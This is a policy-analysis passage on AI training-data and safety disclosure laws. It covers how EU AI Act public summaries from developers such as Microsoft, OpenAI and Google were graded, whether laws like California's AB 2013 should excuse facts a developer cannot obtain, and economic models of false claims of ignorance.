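*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the only systematic study of the summaries. Two of the researchers are at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and the third is at Mozilla, which funded the work. They split the template into 242 small questions, which they call metrics. For example, the template has one field for the developer's name and contact details, and they check each separately.

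Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a score for transparency. Accessibility and comprehension make up a score for usefulness, meaning whether someone such as an author could act on the information. An evaluator scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for importance. The researchers average the results to score each part of the summary and the whole, then convert these scores into letter grades. They leave out questions that do not apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no points for not describing it. They count optional fields to reward developers that volunteer more information.

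In January 2026 the researchers searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
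| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

The researchers concluded that developers can complete the template well if they choose to. In March, they argued in Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that well-funded laboratories should certainly manage what small teams had managed. This is persuasive about staff and money, but the small developers also had easier facts to report. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative seem to have run no crawlers of their own, since the researchers scored them on almost none of the questions about crawling. SpeakLeash did have crawled data to describe, and it scored only 51 percent for usefulness on that part.

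The high grades weaken any claim that the template is impossible to follow, but they do not prove that a company with its own crawler, millions of users and hundreds of suppliers could fill in every field.

The method is also a limited test of how developers handle gaps. The second evaluator checked the first one's scores rather than scoring the summaries independently, so the absence of recorded disagreement is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable. More importantly, a metric scores 0 if the information is absent, so a developer that explained why it lacked a fact might get no more credit than one that left the field empty. Blankvoort and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to state explicitly where no information is available, and a future version of the scoring could give credit for doing so.

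### More summaries, middling grades

Large developers had begun to publish summaries by 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. The lab had graded 38 of them, and the average grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

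By 2 December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models that the lab believed should have a summary but for which it had found none. Small open developers still led. Pleias had the only pair of A+ grades, and the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France each had an A and an A+. OpenAI's summaries all received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's received a C or C+ and a D+, Google's received a C+ and a C, and Phi-4's still ranked last.

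The figure of 46 is preliminary and may include models that need no summary of their own. Developers can use one summary for several versions of a model if the content would be identical. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission may be lawful if Sol is only a version of Luna, although the lab is inclined to treat them as separate models.

### Microsoft's entry for Phi-4

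Phi-4 is a useful test of paragraph 33 because Microsoft released it in December 2024 and could therefore claim the exception. The model's data summary is dated 24 November 2025, well before the 2027 deadline. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as its official EU summary, but graded it because its structure closely matched the template. Some of its questions, such as one about information on consumer groups, are not in the template and resemble items in California's AB 2013, so Microsoft may have written one document for both laws.

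| Subject | Microsoft's entry | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio, video | Not applicable, because the training data had none | No gap |
| Private datasets from other third parties | Cannot provide the information | The underlying data are unavailable |
| Public datasets | "Yes", with no names | None |
| Synthetic data | "Yes", with no account of which models produced it | None |
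| Personal data | Microsoft follows the relevant laws | None |
| Data from Microsoft's own crawlers | No entry | None |

Microsoft explains only one gap, the one on private datasets, which it attributes to the "unavailability of the underlying data", giving loss, corruption and other limits on access as examples. This explanation is weak because the question only asked whether Microsoft had obtained private datasets from third parties such as data brokers. A company can normally answer that from its contracts and invoices, or by asking the people who built the model, even if it has lost the data. Microsoft had released the model less than a year before giving this answer.

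The examples also differ in whether the gap could be filled. Lost data may be unrecoverable, but if Microsoft merely lacks access, it could ask whoever has the data. Because the entry offers these only as examples, readers do not learn which one applies. The wording looks like a stock phrase that could go into any field of any summary.

Elsewhere in the document, Microsoft says that the training data included "acquired academic books and Q&A datasets". These may have come under the commercial licenses it acknowledges in the preceding answer, or they may be the private datasets it says it cannot report on, and Microsoft could have clarified which in one sentence.

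Paragraph 33 requires a developer to state the gap and justify it. Microsoft stated the gap on private datasets but did not mention any effort to fill it or explain why the company's other records could not supply the information. If the AI Office accepts this entry as justified, the requirement to justify gaps will mean very little. Microsoft has until August 2027 to improve the entry.

The other gaps are probably more serious for readers, and paragraph 33 does not excuse them because Microsoft gave no reason for them. A sentence about following the law does not show whether Microsoft used personal data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Phi-4* (2026) page rates the missing list of public datasets and the missing section on crawled data as high-severity problems. Microsoft also did not mark any of these items as confidential, so readers cannot tell whether it lacks the information or chose to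 withhold it.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Before publishing summaries, the largest developers wrote a paragraph or two about training data in other documents. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which lists broad classes of data such as AI-generated synthetic data and material from Google's business operations. These classes are too broad for an author to find out whether Google had copied her website.

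The later summaries are longer, but the AI Accountability Lab kept finding the same three omissions. It found no developer that listed the domains it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Most developers named Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated releases they had used. Some, including the French developer Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners do not know which program to block.

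The lab also criticized each of the three large American developers for something more specific:

- **OpenAI** put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its model documentation, where the lab had to follow several links to find it.
- **Anthropic** wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, leaving readers to guess about the rest. Its summary has no information on domains, even though Reddit sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The lab did credit Anthropic with publishing separate summaries for different models in the same family.
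- **Google** used single summaries for whole families of models, even where the models and their training differed significantly.

The lab's account of these gaps does not mention any company claiming that the facts were unavailable or confidential. A claim of unavailability would be hard to believe for the most common omissions. An engineer has to choose a release of Common Crawl before downloading it. A crawler normally identifies itself to the websites it visits, and its logs show which domains it copied. A developer could have lost the logs of an old crawl, but it should then say so, and it is unlikely that every developer lost them.

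Confidentiality is a more plausible motive for omitting the list of domains. But according to the notice, the Commission already weighed trade secrets when it decided how much detail to require, and it chose the largest domains as a compromise between a full list and none. A developer that omits the list is in effect overriding that decision.

### How developers have explained themselves

Developers have said little in public about why their summaries were late or lacked detail. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. By then the template had been public for about six months. Parts of it are vague, so Google and OpenAI's explanation may have been honest, but four much smaller developers had already worked out what to write.

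Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement*, a French news article from the same month, reports that companies cite "technical complexity" and an inability to trace all their sources precisely. It does not quote any company by name, so this is thin evidence. The article suggests that companies fear copyright lawsuits, and that the summaries would help authors prove their cases.

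Even if developers have trouble tracing their sources, that does not justify a gap in their reports, because the template does not require them to name the original author of every page. No developer could do that, since a model may train on billions of pages, many of them copies of other pages. But a developer that cannot trace a copied poem to the poet can still report, for example, that 4 percent of its text came from one blogging site.

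### The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) date its first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely correct, because Mätzler represents developers of general-purpose models and describes seeing the AI Office's supervision first-hand.

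One set of requests concerned safety and security and went to the developers of the most advanced models. The other concerned copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office, Mondaq reports. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later put the safety group at about 10 companies and the copyright group at about 20, and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received questions. Mondaq's figure may therefore be the total for both groups.

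If Mondaq's description of how recipients were chosen is right, a developer could stay out of the copyright group by publishing a summary or by talking to the AI Office. Even a summary with no list of domains might have been enough. Choosing recipients this way was a sensible start, because it is easier to prove that a summary is missing than that it is poor, but it gave developers more reason to publish a summary than to make it complete.

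Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). No decision on a summary seems to have followed so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but about safety incidents rather than summaries. The AI Office has therefore given no public guidance on what counts as an adequate reason for a gap, whether for an old model or a new one.

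The requests may still have had some effect. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The rise from 39 to 80 summaries overall is weaker evidence, because developers released many new models in those months and the lab kept searching. Twelve of the 16 summaries still ungraded in December were Microsoft's, and several cover early Phi models that went on the market long before August 2025. Microsoft can claim paragraph 33 for those models too, so its entries will show whether its Phi-4 answer is its standard wording.

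## Which facts can be out of a developer's reach, and whether the law should excuse them

A developer can lack a required fact for four reasons. Another party may have it, such as a cloud provider that holds the meter readings. Perhaps nobody recorded it, or someone deleted the record. Establishing it may take too much money or time. Or there may be no known method for establishing it, however much the developer spends.

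Rule 409 covers information that other people hold or that would cost too much to obtain, and paragraph 33 of the EU notice adds lost records. Neither mentions questions that science cannot yet answer, but an AI disclosure form could easily include one, such as how much a model would help an amateur make a virus.

The cause of a gap matters because it shows what could have prevented it. A contract can require a supplier to hand over a fact, a log can preserve it, and an earlier test can establish it in time. If the developer could easily have taken one of these steps but didn't, excusing the gap rewards carelessness.

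### Licenses and origins of training data

Developers take many datasets from public hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where a license label tells users what the creator permits. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets that developers use to fine-tune language models. Depending on the site, 69 to 72 percent had no listed license. The sites' entries were too permissive in 16 to 29 percent of cases, a figure that appears to include datasets with no listed license whose creators had restricted their use.

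The researchers then searched for each license by hand, reading the dataset's paper, its code repository and anything its creators had uploaded. This cut the missing share to about 30 percent. On Hugging Face, they found licenses for 894 of the 1,289 datasets that appeared to have none. So a developer could have found most of the "unknown" licenses by reading a few web pages. Many creators of the remaining datasets had probably never chosen a license, in which case "none declared" is a complete answer.

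Newer figures are no better, although they measure something different. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3 percent of them, at least one link had no declared license. This figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted vague labels such as "other" as undeclared. They also found that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for almost 90 percent of the cases in which a model with a definite license was built on a dataset without one. Developers could therefore close much of the gap by investigating a few popular datasets once and sharing what they learn.

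Copying a dataset's license label is not enough, though. An earlier audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that 96.5 percent of datasets with a permissive label lacked the license text that should accompany it. Some labels are false. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. Jewitt and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude among the models trained on it, and in July 2026 Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a lawsuit over pirated books won approval. A developer that reported "MIT license" for Books3 would have misled readers about the rights even though it copied the label correctly.

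A note made when a public dataset was downloaded would have supplied the source, the date and the stated license. A contract clause could do the same for purchased data. Web pages are harder to document because a crawler's log records where a photograph came from but not who owns it.

But a law need not require the owner's name. California's AB 2013 lists twelve subjects that a training data summary must address (the list is reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). One is the "sources or owners" of the datasets, so a developer can name the websites instead of their owners. Another is whether the data include anything under copyright, and a large web crawl obviously does.

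Old data are the main exception, as they are under the EU template. According to PPC Land, AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, but California enacted it only in September 2024. Developers therefore deserve some relief for records they deleted before then.

### Upstream models

A developer that builds on another company's model usually has to rely on that company for facts about the original training data. Jewitt and colleagues report that only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the field meant for them. Someone who downloads a free model accepts a standard license and has little chance to negotiate for more information. A developer that pays for the model could get the facts through a contract, and a large customer could make a training data summary a condition of the deal.

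Even when an upstream model is well documented, some facts about its training data may be out of a developer's reach. The small language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications on GitHub use, has 21 declared training datasets. Nine of them have no declared license, although the model has a permissive one. A developer that builds on the model can look up those nine datasets but cannot make their creators choose a license.

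It is unclear whether AB 2013 requires any of this. When xAI challenged the law, it asked whether it must describe systems it licenses from others or adapts from their work. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that Judge Jesus Bernal declined to decide because xAI had not alleged that it had such systems. Excusing the developer seems reasonable as long as it names the upstream model, since readers can then ask the company that trained it.

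### What people do with a released model

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments where people use their models, for what tasks, and how usage is changing. A developer can count requests to a model it runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, it can't count requests to the copies other people run. It may know the number of downloads, but one download might serve a million people or nobody.

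A contract requiring users to report what they do would not help much, because license terms tend to disappear as people reuse a model. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a type of license that prohibits certain uses. Jewitt and colleagues found that of 321 applications that build on it and declare a license, 314 dropped those terms. People who ignore a ban on surveillance would presumably also ignore a duty to file reports. A log would not help either, since anyone who runs the model could switch it off.

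The developer can still find some uses of its model. Jewitt and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of Hugging Face models, checked whether each program loaded the model it named, and confirmed 167,959 applications. A developer could run the same search for its own model in a few days, although it would miss private software and most criminal uses. The law should excuse the developer from reporting total usage, which it gave up the ability to measure when it released the weights, but not from running this search.

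Sometimes a developer could log activity but chooses not to. Suppose it promises a hospital that it will not store doctors' conversations with its model. If a law later requires the developer to report how many of those conversations were about dangerous drugs, it cannot recover the number. A law that did not excuse the missing number would push developers to keep medical conversations just to meet the reporting requirement.

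For future reports, however, the developer could sort conversations by subject as they happen, count them and delete the text. Those counts would be enough to produce the usage trends and statistics that Kolt and colleagues want. Privacy should also not excuse a developer that keeps the same conversations for its own purposes, such as training its next model.

### How much a model helps a novice do dangerous biology

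Developers often test a model's knowledge of biology with exam-like questions. A high score does not show that an untrained person could use that knowledge in a laboratory, where much depends on manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question.

The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group, of 77, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 people had only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the tasks model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.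 Participants received goals but no instructions, and the scientists who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. By pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate.

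The range is wide because so few participants completed the core tasks. When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would do so. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also may not have used the models as well as they could have, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and it is a poor guide to the stronger models now on sale.

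The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to a post by one of its researchers for the evaluation group METR (2026). A large developer under SB 53 has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the trial would cost it less than 0.4 percent of one year's revenue, which is not an unreasonable expense. Time is the bigger problem, because developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

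An earlier test would provide part of the answer. Researchers now know roughly how often novices succeed without AI, and METR notes that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. Developers could also share the cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already helped fund this trial, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran it.

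But even a much larger trial would measure how students perform with a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody has a method for estimating a real attacker's chance of success from that. A law should therefore require developers to report which tests they ran and what they found, which they always know, rather than how much their model would actually help an attacker. SB 53 and RAISE already do roughly this for large developers. A waiver becomes relevant if a law requires a particular test that a developer cannot finish in time.

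### Arguments for a waiver

Punishing a developer will not bring back a record that no longer exists. A developer also cannot run a year-long trial in two weeks, and the METR post expresses sympathy for the view that running a trial for every release is infeasible. Legislators can avoid imposing many impossible duties by wording disclosure items carefully, as California did with "sources or owners", but they will not foresee every case.

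A duty with no exceptions can also push developers to give definite answers they can't support. Of the chains Jewitt and colleagues studied that began with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8 percent led to a model with a definite license. People filled the gap even though Hugging Face lets them leave the license blank, and a law that penalized blanks would give them another reason to do so. The researchers advise users to treat missing information about training data as a warning, which users can do only if developers leave the gap visible. A waiver would not stop people from inventing answers, but it would let developers lawfully answer "unknown."

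Small developers have fewer people to search for facts and less money for tests. Mahari and colleagues observe that researchers who train on hundreds of datasets often find documenting them all by hand onerous. The success of small teams with the EU summaries suggests that small developers can document their training data, but not that they can afford a $1.9 million trial. The researchers who graded those summaries say in Tech Policy Press that enforcement should not disadvantage small developers acting in good faith, which is compatible with judging "unreasonable expense" by the size of the company.

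In the United States, a waiver might also help a disclosure law survive in court. A law that forces a company to publish information compels it to speak, so courts review the law under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- **Strict scrutiny** requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Few laws survive it.
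- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* standard**, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, allows compelled commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.

A waiver should help under the two more lenient standards, because a law that excuses fruitless searches is less burdensome and easier to defend as no broader than necessary. It could also keep a factual question from becoming a demand for opinion. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a California law that required online services to report risks to children, partly because the services had to "opine" on those risks. A developer that must state how much its model helps a novice could make a similar complaint. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require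 facts instead of judgments, and a developer would be reporting a fact if it said which tests it ran and that it knows nothing more.

xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013 will test some of this. In March 2026 Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law, although he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit panel seemed skeptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315.

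However, a waiver would not have satisfied xAI. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) objects mainly to revealing trade secrets, which are facts the company has. It also argues that AB 2013 does not make clear how much detail developers must give, so they have to disclose too much to be safe. A clear rule on how far to search would answer part of that second complaint.

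### Arguments against a waiver

Critics of the large developers doubt that these companies would use an excuse honestly. In December 2025, four months after the EU duty to publish summaries took effect but before the AI Office could enforce it, Open Future suggested that developers were buying time, each waiting for another to publish first. Companies that delay without an excuse would presumably use one if the law provided it. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organization that filed a brief in the AB 2013 appeal, describes developers as gatekeepers of information about how their systems work. An official who doubts a developer's claim of ignorance may therefore have to rely on that developer for the evidence.

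This is a good argument against a waiver that developers can claim without explanation. It is weaker against a waiver modeled on Rule 409, which would require a statement that officials could check. Current American laws require no such statement.

A permanent waiver could also discourage record-keeping, though a cutoff date like the one in paragraph 33 reduces that danger. Mahari and colleagues list copyright scrutiny among the reasons developers do not trace their data, so a company that fears a lawsuit already has a motive to keep poor records. Keeping good records after the cutoff is not a great burden. Jewitt and colleagues say that model publishers could record the license of each training dataset in existing documentation, with no new infrastructure.

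The high grades that the small open projects earned for their EU summaries are strong evidence against a waiver for the items those projects completed. If five developers can list their datasets, a sixth that cannot should have to explain why. But the grades are not evidence about facts that none of the projects had to report, such as the total use of a model with public weights.

### Four alternatives to a waiver

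The table shows how each kind of rule would treat three gaps, assuming that the law requires the item.

| Rule | A data broker refuses to name its sources | The developer never looked up a license | A novice trial will end after the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute duty | Breach | Breach | Breach, unless the developer delays release |
| Duty limited to known facts | No entry needed | No entry needed | No entry needed |
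| Silence plus a good-faith defense | A blank is arguably a breach; a reasonable estimate is safe | A blank is arguably a breach | A blank is arguably a breach; a reasonable estimate is safe |
| Later deadline | Breach once the deadline passes | Developer has time to look | Result arrives in time |
| Express waiver like Rule 409 | Excused, with a partial answer and the refusal | Not excused | Possibly excused, with the results of shorter tests |

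AB 2013 imposes a nearly absolute duty. Of the twelve subjects developers must cover, it expressly lets them estimate only the size of the datasets. This strictness works well for facts within developers' control, and it gives them a good reason to keep records and avoid secretive brokers. But it is a poor rule for facts outside their control, because a developer that did everything right is in the same position as one that did nothing.

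If a developer must disclose only the facts it already knows, it can always comply, but it has an incentive not to look for more. Under such a rule, a developer could have left blank all 894 licenses that Mahari and colleagues found by hand. The rule suits test results only if another rule requires the developer to run the tests.

SB 53 and RAISE roughly combine a good-faith defense with no explicit exemption for information a developer cannot obtain. This gives developers a reason to offer a weak guess instead of writing "unknown", because the defense protects an honest estimate more clearly than an admitted gap.

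A later deadline is the best of the four options for slow tests. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest a similar schedule for models that developers use internally. Because some benchmarks are expensive to run, developers would report scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The METR proposal applies only if the developer can still tighten safeguards after release. If the developer has published the weights, a worrying result six months later comes too late. A later deadline also doesn't help if a log has been deleted or a broker will never disclose the information.

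Those cases justify an express waiver. Of the five rules, only this one excuses a developer for a fact it cannot get while still requiring it to look for the fact and tell readers what is missing. Legislators should limit the waiver to facts that an outsider refuses to share, records lost before the duty existed, and searches or tests whose cost is out of proportion to what they would reveal. If no method can settle a question, legislators should rewrite the disclosure item to require the available evidence, because a waiver would excuse every developer every time.

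## Why a claim not to know cannot be taken on trust

An official who reads "not known" on a disclosure form cannot tell whether the developer searched and found nothing or is withholding a fact because it is unfavorable. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly using the example of sellers and buyers. Their models give a rough idea of how many claims of ignorance would be false and which rules would reduce that number.

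### When readers know that the seller has the fact

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the exact number.

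Economists call this process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the others average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would do better to reveal theirs too. The remaining students then average 2.45, so those above 2.45 also reveal their grades. This continues until nobody has a reason to stay silent.

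Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman or a regulated company that chooses which data to show. If communication is free and the regulator can detect when the company withholds data, she should assume the withheld data is very unfavorable, so the company's best response is to disclose everything.

Some items in the AI laws fit this description. A developer knows when it released its model and which uses it restricted, so nobody would believe it if it claimed not to. But the result depends on readers being sure that the developer has the fact, and a waiver is meant for cases where they can't be sure.

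### When the seller may really not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but not affect the company's future earnings. In his model, as Smith explains it, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea and found that managers would disclose only part of what they know. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or is hiding bad news, so they give him what Jiang (2025) calls the "benefit of doubt" in the lecture slides *Module 4*, and managers with bad news take advantage of it.

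These models describe voluntary disclosure, whereas an AI law requires developers to disclose. But if a developer can escape the duty by claiming ignorance, and nobody checks the claim, disclosure is voluntary in practice.

Suppose a law requires every developer to report how often its model refuses dangerous requests, as a score x between 0 (never) and 1 (always). All scores are equally likely, so the average is 0.5. A developer knows its score with probability p. If it knows, it can report the true score or claim not to know. If it doesn't know, it can only say so. Readers believe any reported score. When a developer claims not to know, readers assume its model has the average score of all models whose developers make that claim. Every developer wants readers to think as well of its model as possible.

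A developer that knows its score will report it if it is higher than what readers would otherwise assume. There is therefore a cutoff, t, below which developers conceal. Two groups end up claiming ignorance:

- Developers that really do not know are a fraction 1 − p of the total, and their average score is 1/2.
- Developers that know and conceal are a fraction pt of the total, and their average score is t/2.

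The average score of the two groups together is

v = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well by reporting or concealing, so v = t. Multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0.

With s = √(1 − p), the positive solution is t = s/(1 + s). The honest group is then s² of all developers and the concealing group is s − s², so the two groups together make up s. The share of claims that are false is therefore (s − s²)/s = 1 − s.

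| Chance that a developer knows (p) | Cutoff (t) | Honest claims per 100 developers | False claims per 100 developers | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 50 | 21 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 10 | 22 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

As more developers know their scores, readers grow more suspicious and a smaller share of the informed developers conceal them. But the share of developers who truly don't know falls even faster, so a claim of ignorance becomes less likely to be true. Concealment is most common when 75% of developers know their scores (p = 0.75), and a quarter of all developers then hide them. An unchecked waiver therefore does the most damage for facts that most developers have but a fair number lack.

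Readers cannot solve the problem by assuming lower scores. If nine in ten developers know their scores, readers cannot justifiably assume an average score below 0.24 for those that claim ignorance. Smith notes that this is the lowest average that any pattern of concealment could produce. If readers assumed less, more developers would report, and the average score of the rest would be higher than readers assumed.

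This suspicion harms honest developers, because readers rate their models at 0.24 when the true average is 0.5. These developers would benefit from a way to prove that they do not know, so a waiver that requires evidence of a search would help them as well as the public.

### Penalties and outside evidence

Now suppose officials catch some of the concealers, so that a developer making a false claim expects to lose 0.1 on the same scale. This is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The developer will then conceal only if its score is more than 0.1 below what readers assume, so v = t + 0.1. At p = 0.9, putting this into the formula for v gives

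0.45t² + 0.19t − 0.04 = 0,

and the cutoff falls from 0.24 to about 0.15. The number of concealers falls from 22 to 14 per 100 developers. That is a useful reduction, but about 58 percent of the claims are still false, because the ten honest developers are still outnumbered.

To end concealment entirely, the expected penalty for falsely claiming ignorance would have to be 0.5. If only honest developers claimed ignorance, readers would assume their models scored 0.5, so a developer whose model never refused anything, and therefore scored 0, would gain 0.5 by making the same claim. If officials caught one false claim in ten, the fine would have to be 5, which is five times the difference in score between the worst model and the best.

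Fines under the state AI laws are probably much too small to deter developers from lying about what they know. Suppose the difference between the worst score and the best is worth $100 million in sales. An expected penalty of 0.1, a tenth of that difference, is then $10 million. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the expected fine for a violation can't exceed $1 million even if officials catch every developer that lies.

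The form of the penalty matters too. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied sellers who have a duty to disclose and must pay damages in proportion to the buyer's overpayment if an investigator finds that they withheld something. Over a wide range of cases, raising the damages made sellers disclose less often.

The refusal scores help explain this result. A developer with a score of 0.20 gains 0.04 by concealing it when readers assume 0.24. If the developer expects to pay back half of any such gain, it still keeps 0.02, so a proportional penalty of this size deters nobody. If the penalty goes to buyers, they will also pay more for a silent seller's product, since they may get some of the price back. At p = 0.9, this would raise the cutoff from 0.24 to about 0.30.

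A fine paid to the state avoids that last effect, but a purely proportional fine would still leave the cutoff at 0.24. SB 53 and RAISE scale their penalties to the severity of the violation. If a court measured severity by how bad the hidden fact was, developers hiding mildly bad facts would face only small fines. A fixed minimum fine for any false claim of ignorance would deter them better.

Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modeled a company whose value changes over time and found that the risk of a lawsuit for hiding bad news crowded out announcements of good news. Presumably investors think better of a silent company when hiding bad news can get it sued, so a company with good news gains less by announcing it. Marinovic and Varas still concluded that stricter law may be an efficient way to get companies to share information. Losing some good news would matter little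 for an AI law concerned with dangers.

Outside evidence can also bring out hidden facts, and Jiang lists bad news from other sources as one thing that prompts companies to disclose their own. Suppose independent testers show that no model scores above 0.8. Readers lower their expectations, and the cutoff at p = 0.9 falls from 0.24 to 0.19. A developer that had been hiding a score of 0.22 now does better by reporting it. Reporting it may also reveal that the developer had the score all along.

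### Where AI disclosure differs from the model

The percentages above are only illustrations, because nobody knows p for any real item on an AI form. It also varies a great deal between items. Smith doubts that Dye's model fits company earnings, because a company could hardly have no useful information about its own earnings. It is similarly hard to believe that a developer does not know which websites its own crawler copied, but much more plausible that it does not know where a purchased dataset came from. An official could estimate p from other developers' filings. If 38 of 40 similar companies report a fact, the other two should explain why they do not know it.

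In the model, developers disclose only because readers reward good scores. But customers do not always reward safety. A company that buys an AI system to answer customer emails may not care how the system handles questions about viruses. The developer then gains little even from a good score, and may claim ignorance to avoid the work of reporting. Readers could infer less from a claim of ignorance than they can in the model, and developers would make such claims more often.

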